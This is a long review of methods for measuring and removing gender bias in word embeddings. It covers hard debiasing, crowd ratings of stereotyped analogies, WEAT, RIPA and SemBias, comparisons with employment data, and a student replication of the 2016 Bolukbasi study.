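Debiasing requires someone to decide which words are neutral. The researchers searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female" and "husband" and picked out 218 gender-specific words by hand. They then trained a classifier to find more among the full 3 million terms, which gave a list of 6,449. The program neutralizes every word not on the list, so "nurse", "midwife" and "skirts" lose their gender, while "queen" and "beard" keep it.

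Finally, equalizing adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. In the original embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother". The program makes the two words' vectors identical except along g, where it places them at equal distances on either side of zero. Every neutral word is then equally close to both. The researchers acknowledge a drawback. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and equalizing erases that difference. They also tried a gentler version, soft debiasing, which removed fewer stereotypes.

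After hard debiasing, workers still rated about as many pairs appropriate as before, and the embedding did equally well on standard benchmarks. Its scores on two tests of whether related words have similar vectors went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. The query "he is to doctor as she is to ?" now returned "physician" instead of "nurse".

### Why the stereotypes had to disappear

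Pair generation ranks pairs by how well the step from y to x lines up with the step from "he" to "she". Equalizing leaves "she" and "he" different only along g, so she − he now points exactly along the gender direction. Neutralizing leaves x and y with nothing along g. For any two neutral words, then,

$$(\text{she} - \text{he}) \cdot (x - y) \;\propto\; g \cdot x - g \cdot y = 0 - 0 = 0$$

and the pair scores zero. Nurse:surgeon could not have appeared on the new list, however strongly the embedding still associated nursing with women in other ways. The same goes for 24 of the 29 pairs that made up the original 19%, because neither word in them is among the 218 that the program left alone.

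The program still had to print 150 pairs, and it could only find them among the gender-specific words. Every pair in the published list for the debiased embedding contains at least one of the 218. Some pairs are odd, such as elephant:lion, which appears because "lion" counts as male. The 6% refers to the few stereotypes that remain, such as hostess:bartender and maid:housekeeper, which also involve words whose gender the researchers had kept on purpose.

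The same arithmetic explains the improved answer about doctors. After debiasing, a neutral word is equally similar to "she" and "he", so those two terms cancel in the 3CosAdd sum and only similarity to "doctor" remains. Among neutral words, the software therefore returns the nearest permitted neighbour of "doctor", and it would do the same for "she is to doctor as he is to ?".

The crowd test could detect only stereotypes stored in the gender direction. It could still have shown that a programming error had left stereotypes in the list, or that the correction had destroyed the queen:king analogy.

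Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that such stereotypes might exist and called them indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", perhaps because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. They measured this bias by calculating how much of the similarity between two words disappears when the gender direction is removed, which was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". This measure has the same limitation as the crowd test, since it is zero for any two words the program has already neutralized.

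They also looked at which occupations were closest to the softball end of the line from softball to football after debiasing. "Receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse" dropped out of the top five and "infielder" and "major leaguer" entered it, though "bookkeeper" only fell from second to fourth. The researchers called the change promising but noted that they had no correct answers to compare it with.

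### Finding gender without the gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the debiased embedding in ways that do not depend on g. They labelled each word male or female according to which way it leaned in the original embedding, then tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors alone.

In one test, they had a standard program sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters by similarity, without seeing the labels. In another, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male and compared that count with the word's own original lean. In the third, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and asked it to label 4,000 others.

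| Test | Original embedding | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their label | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation between a word's old lean and its male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation for occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| Unseen words the classifier labelled correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first and last rows. The correction made the labels somewhat harder to recover, but most of the information was still there. Gonen and Goldberg got similar results for a method meant to keep gender separate while the embedding is being trained.

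Their explanation is that debiasing barely changes how similar neutral words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In the 2016 paper, the average cosine between 327 occupations and the gender direction, ignoring its sign, was 0.08. Removing a component of that size turns a vector by less than five degrees. If two occupations had a cosine of 0.5 with each other and each had a lean of 0.08, debiasing would change their cosine to 0.497 if they leaned the same way, or 0.510 if they leaned opposite ways. The benchmark scores held for much the same reason that the clusters did.

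It is less clear that the clusters consist of stereotypes, and nobody asked crowd workers whether they looked stereotypical. The most male words on Gonen and Goldberg's list include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most female include "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". A clustering program would probably separate sport from childcare in any news embedding, and the clusters would match the male and female labels because the sports pages are mostly about men. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but are similar because both concern mathematics.

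Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry doesn't depend on the answer, though. They dismiss gender analogies as "party tricks" and are more concerned about a program that learns from past hiring decisions to prefer men's CVs. Words that tend to go with men are enough for a program to learn this preference, and the debiased embedding still groups those words together.

### A defence of removing the gender direction

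In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) replied that the debiasing method does what it should, provided researchers apply it properly and don't expect too much of it.

Their argument starts from what word2vec learns. Training gives each word a second vector for its role as context, and the product of one word's vector with another's context vector approximates how strongly the two words associate in the text. "Nurse" is therefore equally associated with "man" and "woman" if its vector has the same product with both context vectors. If the context vectors are just scaled copies of the ordinary ones, this condition becomes

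$$\vec{\text{nurse}} \cdot (\vec{\text{man}} - \vec{\text{woman}}) = 0$$

which is what projection guarantees. The corrected embedding is then the one that word2vec would have learned from a text in which every neutral word associated equally with "man" and "woman".

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the text's statistics perfectly, that researchers don't rescale the vectors to length 1 before debiasing, and that they remove every direction in which the base pairs differ, not just the main one. The 2016 correction didn't meet the last two conditions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

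Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the base pairs used. Removing man − woman does not ensure that a word is equally associated with "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters. The two papers are compatible, since a text could mention nurses equally often with "man" and "woman" and still mention them alongside receptionists and caregivers.

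Ethayarajh and colleagues made a more damaging criticism of the list of gender-specific words. They checked which of the 2016 analogies survived the correction in an embedding they had trained on Wikipedia. Among strongly gendered analogies, 80.0% of the biased ones survived and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, the reverse of what the correction was intended to do. They blamed the list, which they say includes "wolf cub" and omits "godfather".

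This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 appendix. The 218 words printed there do include "godfather", and the debiased list still contains queen:king, aunt:uncle and dozens of similar pairs. Training on Wikipedia would not make "queen" a neutral word, so Ethayarajh and colleagues may have used a different version of the list. Their own method of choosing words preserved 94.9% of the strong appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones.

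They also proposed a new measure of gender association, the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For one base pair x–y it is

$$\text{RIPA}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot \frac{\vec{x} - \vec{y}}{\|\vec{x} - \vec{y}\|}$$

This score resembles the 2016 projection but keeps each word vector's original length. Under the assumptions of the proof, the score is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely w is to occur near x than near y. Researchers can therefore calculate the expected score from the text and compare it with the embedding's actual score.

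For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was almost the same in the text (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 words from the stereotypical analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047, while "doctor" had a slight female association in both. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase from text to embedding to shared contexts, which can place words closer together in the embedding even if they seldom occur side by side in the text.

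RIPA doesn't require human raters, but in this experiment Ethayarajh and colleagues took their biased and appropriate words from the analogies that crowd workers had judged in 2016.

### Are scores without raters more dependable?

The most widely used alternative to crowd ratings is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. A researcher chooses two sets of target words, such as careers (X) and family (Y), and two sets of attribute words, such as male (A) and female (B). Each target word gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

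$$s(w, A, B) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(w, a) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size is the average score for X minus the average for Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It ranges from −2 to 2. Gonen and Goldberg ran three of these tests on the debiased embedding, using first names to represent gender. Female names were still significantly associated with family and the arts, and male names with careers, mathematics and science, though the result for science was only just significant (p = 0.047).

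WEAT requires no votes, but its results can depend on which words the tester chooses. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT rates "door" as more male than "curtain" when "masculine" and "feminine" stand for gender, but more female when "man" and "woman" do. The effect size was 2 both times, because it can only be 2 or −2 when each set has one word. Real tests use longer lists, so this is an extreme case. The researchers also proved that WEAT can rate a neutral word as gendered merely because the male and female attribute words differ in how often they appear in the text.

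Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of base pair matters. They used each of the ten base pairs from 2016 to label 320 professions male or female, then calculated kappa, a measure of agreement, across the ten sets of labels. Kappa was 0.45 for the original projection, 0.42 for RIPA, and 0.29 for a measure based on Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour counts. With RIPA, "surgeon" is male when the base pair is she–he and female when it is woman–man. All ten pairs gave the same label to only about a quarter of professions under the projection or RIPA, and to fewer than 15% under the neighbour measure.

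For comparison, the published votes give a kappa of about 0.35 for the ten crowd workers' judgements of stereotypes. Kappa depends on the items and on how common each label is, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they give no reason to think that ten base pairs are more consistent with each other than ten crowd workers are.

Some of these disagreements are trivial, because a profession with a score near zero can switch sides after a tiny change. But the sizes of the scores were also unstable. Switching base pairs moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected RIPA to give nearly the same results for king–queen as for man–woman. Zhang and colleagues found that switching between those pairs reversed the direction of 91 professions (28%). Even capitalizing (gal, guy) as (Gal, Guy) reduced agreement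 on the professions almost to chance.

The scores also did poorly on words with a correct or expected gender. Zhang and colleagues collected words for male and female animals, such as "rooster" and "hen", and traits that a psychological inventory classes as masculine or feminine. Agreement averaged between 0.15 and 0.42 for the animals and below 0.2 for the traits. With woman–man as the base pair, the neighbour measure labelled "bull" female and "compassionate" male.

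Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more favourable conclusion about base pairs, finding that 23 of them, taken together, were acceptably consistent. They trained embeddings on three collections of text with two methods, 32 times each, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Most scores hardly changed between runs, so the instability that Zhang and colleagues found is unlikely to come from chance in training.

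The two results conflict less than they seem to. Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how dependable an average of many items is, and set the bar at 0.7. For k items with an average correlation of r, the standardised version of alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

With 23 base pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs is enough for a reliability of 0.7. Averaging over many pairs can give a stable score even though any two of them often disagree, which is a good reason not to rely on she–he alone.

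Du and colleagues were less satisfied with the scoring rules, because the projection, RIPA and the neighbour measure gave inconsistent results for most words and base pairs. The degree of inconsistency depended largely on the method used to train the embedding. The rules' scores for target words still had correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. The study addressed only whether the scores are consistent, and consistent scores could still measure something other than social bias.

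Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, object to summarising bias in a single number. WEAT averages the cosines for each word and then averages those averages, which hides how much the individual cosines vary. To show how this can mislead, they simulated 10,000 tests with eight words in each target group and no bias, and report that about 38% gave an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27.

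That percentage appears to be a mistake. With no real difference between two groups of eight, the effect size has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}} = 0.5$$

so 1.27 is about two and a half standard errors from zero and should turn up in roughly 1% of tests. Their own calculation for one simulated sample, in which they reshuffled the words between the groups, gave 0.9% for the same value.

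Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's stronger argument is that most studies don't include control words, so a reader can't tell whether a similarity is unusual. They added neutral words and ordinary words about people, then used a statistical model to estimate the average distance from each gendered word to each kind of attribute, with a range of plausible values. In the Google News embedding, words like "she" and "uncle" were about as close to the other gender's stereotypes as to their own, and closer to both than to neutral words. In an embedding trained on Reddit posts, hard debiasing mostly shifted the two sets of stereotypes in the same direction, so their relative positions changed little.

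The ranges were wide, partly because the word lists were short. The model also lacks WEAT's subtraction of a word's similarity to "he" from its similarity to "she", which cancels whatever makes that word generally close to both. Without the subtraction, those differences between words add noise, and a typical gender lean of about 0.05 is easy to miss. Failing to find a clear difference this way is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

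### From scores to applications

Researchers mostly care about bias in embeddings because it might affect the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts this effect. They made embeddings more or less biased, built applications on them, and measured both WEAT and the applications' errors. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, and the other detected hate speech. The pronoun application counted as biased if it did better on sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one with a male physician and a female secretary, than on the same sentences with the genders swapped.

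Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores and bias in applications had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out hard debiasing because, after Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing bias in the applications. The prediction is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

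Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought the comparison unfair because the WEAT lists were about subjects like mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun sentences were about jobs. When they repeated it with words from the application's own test data, the correlation was moderate to high for some measures of application bias, but there was still little or none for others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that results for language models are also sensitive to the choice of data. One bias score correlated strongly with behaviour on the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers calculated it on another dataset.

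Research on large language models has not settled whether bias in a pretrained model carries over to the tasks it performs. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metric on models before and after prompting and found that it can. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. The title of an August 2026 paper, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, states the opposite result for decisions. Testing a model's outputs directly is an alternative, but *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten such tests on ten frontier models and found that they disagreed about which models were more biased.

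Researchers still use embeddings, including current ones, to score words for gender. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) scores 103,429 terms with 12 models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the small Qwen3 embedding model. Averaging over several models should make the scores depend less on any one training method. Training method was the largest source of disagreement between scoring rules in the study by Du and colleagues.

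Current embeddings represent whole documents, and gender is very easy to recover from them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used text-embedding-3-large on the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts of people applying for admission. Given the vectors for one woman and one man, a simple model could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. This doesn't show that the embedding contains stereotypes, since an application can reveal gender in ordinary ways, such as a pronoun in a reference letter. But it does allow a selection program to use gender, which was Gonen and Goldberg's worry. When the researchers trained such programs on biased past evaluations, the programs learned the bias.

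## Crowd ratings as a yardstick: occupations, test sets and automatic bias discovery

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked ten crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. These ratings are easier to interpret than the votes on analogies because they don't depend on which partner the software finds for a word. They had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' projections onto the she–he direction. Later researchers used crowd judgements as a standard for testing embeddings.

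### What a correlation of 0.51 means

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if both put the occupations in the same order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 means that the embedding's scores match the workers' ratings on which of two randomly chosen occupations is more female about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

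The agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the workers rated about as many occupations as the 327 that the researchers used elsewhere, the standard error would be about 0.06. But agreement on two pairs in three is too low to rely on the embedding's result for a particular job.

Disagreement between workers probably explains little of the shortfall. If votes on occupations were about as consistent as the votes on analogies (a kappa of 0.35), the average of ten votes would have a reliability of roughly 0.84. Perfectly reliable ratings would then have raised the correlation only to about 0.56.

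The researchers don't make clear how they turned three possible answers into one score. They describe a scale from 0 to 10 for how stereotypical an occupation is, on which "nurse" and "carpenter" could both score 10. Correlating the score with a line from "he" to "she" makes sense only if the score also has a male end and a female end, so they presumably counted male and female votes in opposite directions. The appendix includes the forms for three other crowd tasks but not for this one.

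### Words the crowd thought of

The she–he comparison had also matched the crowd's labels for most of the words that workers volunteered as male or female. The researchers repeated it with nine other base pairs:

| Base pair | Gendered by definition | Gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
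| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

The female–male pair did worst on stereotypes, although it names the two genders outright. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that even "male" leans towards the female side of the embedding, and speculate that phrases like "male nurse" are the reason.

The percentages look much better than the correlation for occupations. They also seem to conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that bias measures based on gendered word pairs are not robust. The difference probably arises because the crowd's most frequent suggestions are strongly gendered, while a long list of occupations includes many that are close to neutral. The word lists also had no neutral category, so they can show that the embedding usually matches the direction of people's stereotypes,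 but not how often it assigns a gender to words for which people have no stereotype.

The form for this task also revealed its purpose by thanking workers at the end for helping to make "Artificially Intelligent systems that aren't prejudiced". This may have encouraged them to list well-known examples. Crowd workers helped to build the debiased embedding as well as judge it. The notes to the researchers' code, copied on ecosyste.ms' *Debiaswe* page, describe the word pairs for equalizing as partly crowdsourced.

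### Stereotypes or employment?

Most nurses are women, and both journalists and crowd workers know this. So the embedding and the ratings could correlate simply because both reflect who does which job. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, tried to separate this explanation from shared stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave them the 2016 occupation ratings, and James Zou worked on both studies.

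Instead of relying on one base pair, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of 20 female words into one vector, f, and those of 20 male words into another, m. They measured an occupation's gender association by comparing its distance from each:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \|w - m\| - \|w - f\|$$

A positive score means the word is closer to the female average. The employment figure is the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015 minus the percentage of men.

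Across all occupations with employment data, this difference accounted for 50% of the variation in the Google News embedding's scores (r² = 0.499). Jobs with similar numbers of men and women had scores close to zero. In separate regressions on the smaller set of occupations that also had crowd ratings, employment explained 45% of the variation and the crowd ratings explained 66%.

An r² of 0.66 corresponds to a correlation of 0.81, much higher than the 0.51 from 2016. The preprint, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), lists only 44 occupations with crowd ratings, nearly all common jobs such as teacher, mechanic and dentist. Familiar jobs may have clearer stereotypes and more reliable vectors, and averaging 20 words for each gender should also reduce noise. The two figures are also different kinds of correlation, because 0.51 compares ranks.

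The preprint also reports a regression with both predictors, which the main text of the published version leaves out. The crowd ratings remained significant (p < 10⁻⁵), but employment did not (p > 0.2). If two jobs employ the same share of women, the one people think of as more feminine tends to be closer to the female words in the embedding, but the share of women doesn't reliably predict a job's position among jobs with the same rating. Garg and colleagues concluded that the embedding follows stereotypes more closely than it follows employment.

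They reached a similar conclusion in a second way. They used employment to predict both the embedding's score and the crowd rating for each job, then compared the errors, or residuals. The residuals had a correlation of 0.65 in the preprint and 0.811 in the published version, so in both, when the embedding scored a job as more female than its workforce would suggest, people tended to rate it that way too.

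The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. It is almost identical to the ordinary correlation between the embedding and the ratings, as if taking employment into account had changed nothing. The correlation between residuals depends on three ordinary correlations, where b is the embedding's bias, c the crowd rating and s the employment figure:

$$r_{bc \cdot s} = \frac{r_{bc} - r_{bs}\,r_{cs}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{bs}^2)(1 - r_{cs}^2)}}$$

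With the published values for the first two, the result is 0.811 only if the correlation between ratings and employment is about 0.38 or 0.96. The preprint's figures imply a more believable correlation of about 0.79. A correlation of 0.38 or 0.96 would also mean that employment still helps to predict the embedding's scores once we know the ratings, which contradicts the preprint's joint regression. The published 0.811 may therefore be a mistake, and 0.65 seems safer and still supports the main conclusion.

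Employment may still have an effect. With only 44 occupations, a modest effect could easily fail to reach significance. The employment figures are also imprecise, because they date from 2015 while the news articles are older, and the researchers had to match census categories to single words by hand. Chemists, for example, count as both "chemist" and "scientist". Such errors make a predictor look weaker than it is. The crowd ratings also already include much of what the workers know about employment.

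Embeddings may also match people's stereotypes much better for occupations, such as carpenter and librarian, than for personality traits, such as "quarrelsome" and "fickle". Garg and colleagues compared the embedding bias of 230 personality adjectives with stereotype scores from surveys in 1977 and 1990, using embeddings trained on text from the matching decades. The relationship was statistically significant in both periods, but r² was as low as 0.095, a correlation of about 0.31.

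### Ratings or labour statistics?

Unlike crowd ratings, employment figures don't depend on how a form is worded or who fills it in, and they exist for periods when nobody was collecting ratings. Garg and colleagues compared embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990 with census data. The embeddings and the census data were related in every decade, but the names of jobs held equally by men and women were consistently closer to the male words. Researchers can detect this bias toward men because the census shows which jobs were evenly split.

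But governments only collect certain statistics. We can't use a census to check whether sewing:carpentry or lovely:brilliant matches reality, because there are no official figures on who is brilliant. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) goes beyond employment by comparing places instead of words. It correlates embedding biases from 2018 Twitter data for 99 countries and 51 US regions with gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health. This method still can't check most individual words.

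The choice between ratings and statistics also affects what counts as bias. Suppose "nurse" leans female by exactly as much as the share of women in nursing predicts. The embedding is then accurate by the standard of labour statistics but biased by the 2016 definition, because the word "nurse" has no gender. Better employment data wouldn't settle this disagreement. Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that such associations may sometimes capture useful statistics, but recommend removing them in most cases because software that uses them could amplify existing inequality.

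### SemBias, a fixed test

Collecting new ratings for every corrected embedding is slow, so researchers built a test that needs no raters. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, introduced SemBias, a multiple-choice test with four word pairs in each question:

- a definitional pair, such as waiter–waitress
- a stereotypical pair, such as doctor–nurse
- two unrelated pairs, such as dog–cat and cup–lid

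The embedding's answer is the pair whose difference lines up best with he − she, and the correct answer is the definitional pair. Zhao and colleagues made 440 questions by combining each of 22 definitional pairs with each of 20 stereotypical ones. They drew the unrelated pairs from a list of 29 in an existing test of word relations.

They used SemBias to compare three embeddings trained on Wikipedia: GloVe, GloVe after hard debiasing, and their own GN-GloVe, which tries to confine gender to one of the numbers in each vector. They also reported results for a subset of 40 questions based on two definitional pairs that they had left out of GN-GloVe's training:

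| Embedding | Questions | Definitional | Stereotypical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | all 440 | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | all 440 | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| GN-GloVe | all 440 | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| GloVe | subset of 40 | 57.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | subset of 40 | 25% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| GN-GloVe | subset of 40 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

GN-GloVe's 97.7% is less impressive because its training pushes apart known male and female words, including 20 of the 22 definitional pairs in the test. GN-GloVe still does best on the subset, which is a fairer comparison, but the subset's 40 questions all depend on the same two definitional pairs.

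On the subset, the hard-debiased embedding did almost exactly as well as random guessing, which would give 25%, 25% and 50%. One possible reason is that the list of gender-specific words omitted these two pairs. Debiasing would then have removed the gender component from these words too, leaving the choice between the four options mostly to noise. The two pairs account for 30 of this embedding's 70 wrong answers on the full test.

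The 440 questions therefore provide much less evidence than 440 independent ones would. In any embedding, each pair has a single score, so 42 scores determine every comparison between a definitional and a stereotypical pair. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) uses confidence intervals to show that its best method beats both GloVe and the hard-debiased version, but these intervals treat the questions as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

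Later papers also differ in what they report. *Gender-preserving Debiasing* aims for a high definitional score and a low stereotypical one. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) reports only the share of definitional answers, which ranges from 80% to 98% on the full test and from 10% to 75% on the subset. One method scored 86% on the full test and 10% on the subset.

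Even a perfect SemBias score would show only that definitional pairs rank above stereotypical ones. If waiter–waitress had a cosine of 0.6 with he − she and doctor–nurse had 0.5, the embedding would get that question right despite a strong stereotype. This may be why SemBias and the older projection measure give different results. Zhao and colleagues found an average projection for occupations of 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing, which makes hard debiasing clearly the best by that measure.

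SemBias also depends on earlier judgements about what counts as a stereotype. Zhao and colleagues call the dataset "newly annotated", but they don't explain how they chose the 20 stereotypical pairs or say whether anyone rated them. Their example, doctor–nurse, is the same one that workers saw on the 2016 form before they voted, and Kai-Wei Chang co-wrote both papers. Researchers who use the test accept these 20 pairs as stereotypes, usually without asking anyone else to judge them.

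### An algorithm proposes, a crowd decides

A fixed list can't reveal a bias its compilers didn't think of. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) therefore used an algorithm to search for associations without specifying the social groups in advance. Adam Kalai, another of the 2016 researchers, was on the team.

The algorithm sorts thousands of American first names into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors, and 30,000 common words into 64 categories, such as food or occupations. Within each category, it finds the three words most closely associated with each group of names. To filter out chance associations, it compares each one with 10,000 random rotations of the word vectors, which destroy any real link between words and names. The name groups differed by gender, race and age, although the algorithm had no information about any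 of these.

Swinger and colleagues then asked crowd workers in the United States about society's stereotypes. Workers saw the words and picked the matching group of names, without knowing the algorithm's answer. The researchers decided against showing workers an association and asking whether it was a stereotype, because people can convince themselves of almost any suggestion. For example, someone could find a reason to link the colour red with nearly any group.

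For one set of words, "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman", workers could choose from eight groups of names, four of them mostly female. They most often chose the same group as the algorithm: Janice, Jeanette, Lenna, Mattie and Marylynn. The average year of birth for that group was 1968, so the workers seem to have recognised a stereotype about age as well as gender. Their choice is much stronger evidence than a "yes" to nurse:surgeon, because they had seven other groups to choose from.

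Across three embeddings, workers chose from an average of 8.1 groups, and their most common choice matched the algorithm's 65% of the time. Guessing would match about one time in eight. The match rate was 72% for the Google News embedding and 80% for fastText vectors trained on web pages, but only 48% for GloVe vectors. The most common choice didn't need a majority, since five votes could be enough with eight options and 18 workers.

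Swinger and colleagues also screened their crowd workers. Many people in pilot tests didn't know the names, so workers first took a quiz on which names belonged together, and only 37% passed. Workers then earned a bonus for agreeing with most of the others. The bonus is a sensible way to get people to report common beliefs instead of their own, but it also discourages answers that few others would think of.

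When Swinger and colleagues ran the algorithm on the hard-debiased embedding, the names still separated clearly by gender, but the most male and most female groups had far fewer significant associations with other words. Hard debiasing had apparently removed some of these associations.

### Associations that raters don't recognise

The 35% of cases in which the crowd and the algorithm disagreed are harder to interpret. The algorithm may have picked up noise, or it may have found a real association that the workers had never come across. GloVe's lower agreement with the crowd could mean that its associations are less accurate or only less familiar to the workers.

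Swinger and colleagues note that an American expert might not think to test an embedding for caste bias, so prejudice against people with certain Indian surnames could go unnoticed. Their algorithm could in principle find this prejudice, but a crowd of American workers would probably not recognise it either, and so would fail to confirm it. The researchers asked another group of workers to rate how offensive the associations were, but included only those that the first crowd had matched. An offensive association that the first crowd didn't know therefore could not have appeared among those rated most offensive.

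The 2016 votes have the same limitation, and so does SemBias, because its stereotypical pairs are ones that somebody already considered stereotypes. A correction could remove all 20 of these stereotypes and leave others untouched without lowering its score. *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (2018) proposes using crowds to look for stereotypes that researchers don't know are in their data, and looks beyond gender and occupations. This approach would still miss stereotypes that the crowd workers don't recognize.

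Labour statistics can sometimes reveal a skew that raters miss. If an embedding placed geologists much closer to women than women's share of jobs in geology would predict, a comparison with employment data would show this even if no rater had heard of such a stereotype. We still couldn't tell from the comparison, or from the raters' failure to flag it, whether the skew came from prejudice in the text or from noise in training.

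## Repeating the study: the same word pairs, a different crowd

In the 2016 experiment, a program produced the word pairs and people judged them. Generating the pairs again is fairly easy because the Google News embedding and the code are public. Repeating the judgements requires recruiting new people, whose answers may differ by chance, because they see things differently, or because stereotypes have changed.

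### Rerunning the code

In 2022, Ellis and colleagues, four computer science students at Carleton College, rebuilt the method as a one-term project. Their project is coursework rather than a published replication, but they report enough numbers for readers to check it.

The students used the 218 gender-specific words that Bolukbasi and colleagues had picked by hand to train the same kind of classifier, a linear support vector machine. This method finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of vectors. Their classifier labelled 6,399 of the 3 million terms as gender-specific, compared with 6,449 in 2016, and 88% of those 6,399 were also on the original list.

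The students add that their list lacks 749 of the original words, which they give as 10%. That can't be right, because 749 is almost 12% of the original 6,449. It is also 11.7% of the students' 6,399 words, so it is probably the number of their words that the original list lacks. The two lists would then share 5,650 words, and the totals would be close because the new list lacks about 800 of the original words but adds nearly as many.

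This probably made little difference to the analogies, because the 2016 classifier supplied only words from outside the 26,377 terms that the program searched for pairs. Some of the disputed words also hardly matter because they are nonsense. The original list counts "Senate Permanent Subcommittee" as gender-specific, and the students' list counts "guh". The students attribute the differences to small variations in how the training started. They may also have used slightly different training data, since they mention the first 27,000 words of the embedding, while the 2016 researchers used their filtered list.

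The students report that their analogies "matched those of the paper", but they don't say how many they compared. Their table gives the ranks of eleven pairs. Nine are in the top 150 and also on the 2016 list. Homemaker:schoolteacher ranks 774th and is not on the 2016 list.

The remaining pair is midwife:doctor, the only one that all ten workers called a stereotype in the full 2016 paper. The students rank it 154th, so it would have just missed their top 150. Scores are close together there (0.268 for the 136th pair and 0.259 for midwife:doctor), so a small difference in how the two programs removed duplicates could explain why it missed. The cut-off at 150 is also arbitrary, and the most stereotypical pair in the experiment was only just included.

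The students' results match the 2016 results less closely after debiasing. Under the 2016 formulas, any two neutral words should then score zero. The students' scores for such pairs, like sewing:yarn and registered nurse:nursing, run from 0.01 to 0.08, so some step in their version must have differed slightly. At least one pair near the top also differed. The 2016 list paired "heroine" with "protagonist", but the students' list paired it with "villain", in 127th place.

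### Old votes for a new list

The students didn't ask anyone to rate their pairs. Because their analogies matched the original ones, they reused the 2016 votes and got the same 19%. That is reasonable for a term's project, but it means their 19% doesn't independently confirm the original result.

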